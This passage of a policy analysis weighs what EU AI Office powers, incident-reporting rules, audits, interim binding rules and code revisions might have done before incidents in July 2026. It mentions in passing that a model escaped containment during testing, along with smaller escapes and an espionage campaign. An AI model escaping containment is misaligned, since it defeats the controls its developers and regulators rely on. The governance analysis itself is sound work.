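The AI Office could then have formally asked Anthropic about the espionage campaign in November 2025. Claude was already on the market, so nobody could have objected that the Act excludes testing. The Office could also have asked every large developer how it contained the models it was testing. The answers might not have exposed the weakness that led to the July incidents, since the companies may not have known about it. But the argument over whether the Act covers testing would have started before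 a model escaped during a test.

Formal demands might have made companies less candid than they were during the cooperative grace year, because companies usually answer such demands through lawyers. An official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers even after it gained its powers. The power to make formal demands would also need a penalty for not replying, like the one behind Ofcom's first fine, or companies could treat a demand as another informal letter. Staffing is a harder limit. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

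Making reporting duties apply immediately would have changed less, because the EU's duty to report serious incidents had already applied since August 2025. The weakness was the Act's unclear definition of a serious incident. A rule covering near misses and incidents during development would have helped more than an earlier start date, because it could have alerted the AI Office to any smaller escapes before July 2026.

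Auditors could have looked inside companies even if the dispute about testing remained unsettled, because a contract or a separate law can give them access regardless of what the AI Act covers. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include models used only inside companies, and want serious incidents to trigger new reviews. They also warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. A yearly audit in autumn 2025 might therefore have revealed little about the models under test the following July. The most thorough audits possible at the time relied heavily on what the company told the auditor. Auditors would have been good at checking whether a company had and followed a containment procedure, but much worse at discovering that the procedure did not work. Even Illinois's audits will not start until 2028.

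Interim binding rules are attractive because a short list of minimum requirements can apply while experts write the full text, but they are hard to pass in time. The omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to law, even though lawmakers treated it as urgent. At that speed, an interim rule proposed in August 2025 would have taken effect around April 2026, only four months before the Commission's powers began. Such rules are therefore useful mainly if legislators write them into the original statute. The AI Act has such a fallback for high-risk systems, which lets the Commission issue binding "common specifications" if the standards process fails. Lawmakers postponed the deadline instead, which was easier but delayed protection for the people the rules are meant to serve.

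An interim rule for general-purpose models could have penalized breaches of the simplest duties from August 2025. Publishing a training-data summary requires little new science, and a fine for not publishing one would probably have produced more summaries. A binding rule on how to contain an agent would have been much riskier to write because people knew so little about what works.

Scheduled revisions are the usual way to keep a code up to date. Prović called for updates at regular, predictable intervals, and the drafters had recommended a full review every two years. On that schedule, the first review would have begun in July 2027, too late to affect the period in question. A yearly revision could have taken effect in July 2026, but if drafting had again taken eight months, it would have had to start in November 2025. The drafters would have known by then about the shop experiment and perhaps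 the espionage campaign, but not about the models of 2026 or the break-ins.

Frequent revisions would also give companies less reason to build anything expensive before a draft was final, because they would always be facing a new one. Ofcom's amendment on intimate images took 15 months from draft to effect, even though it concerned a technique that some platforms already used. A faster procedure limited to a few technical measures, such as which tests to run on agents, would avoid reopening the whole code each time.
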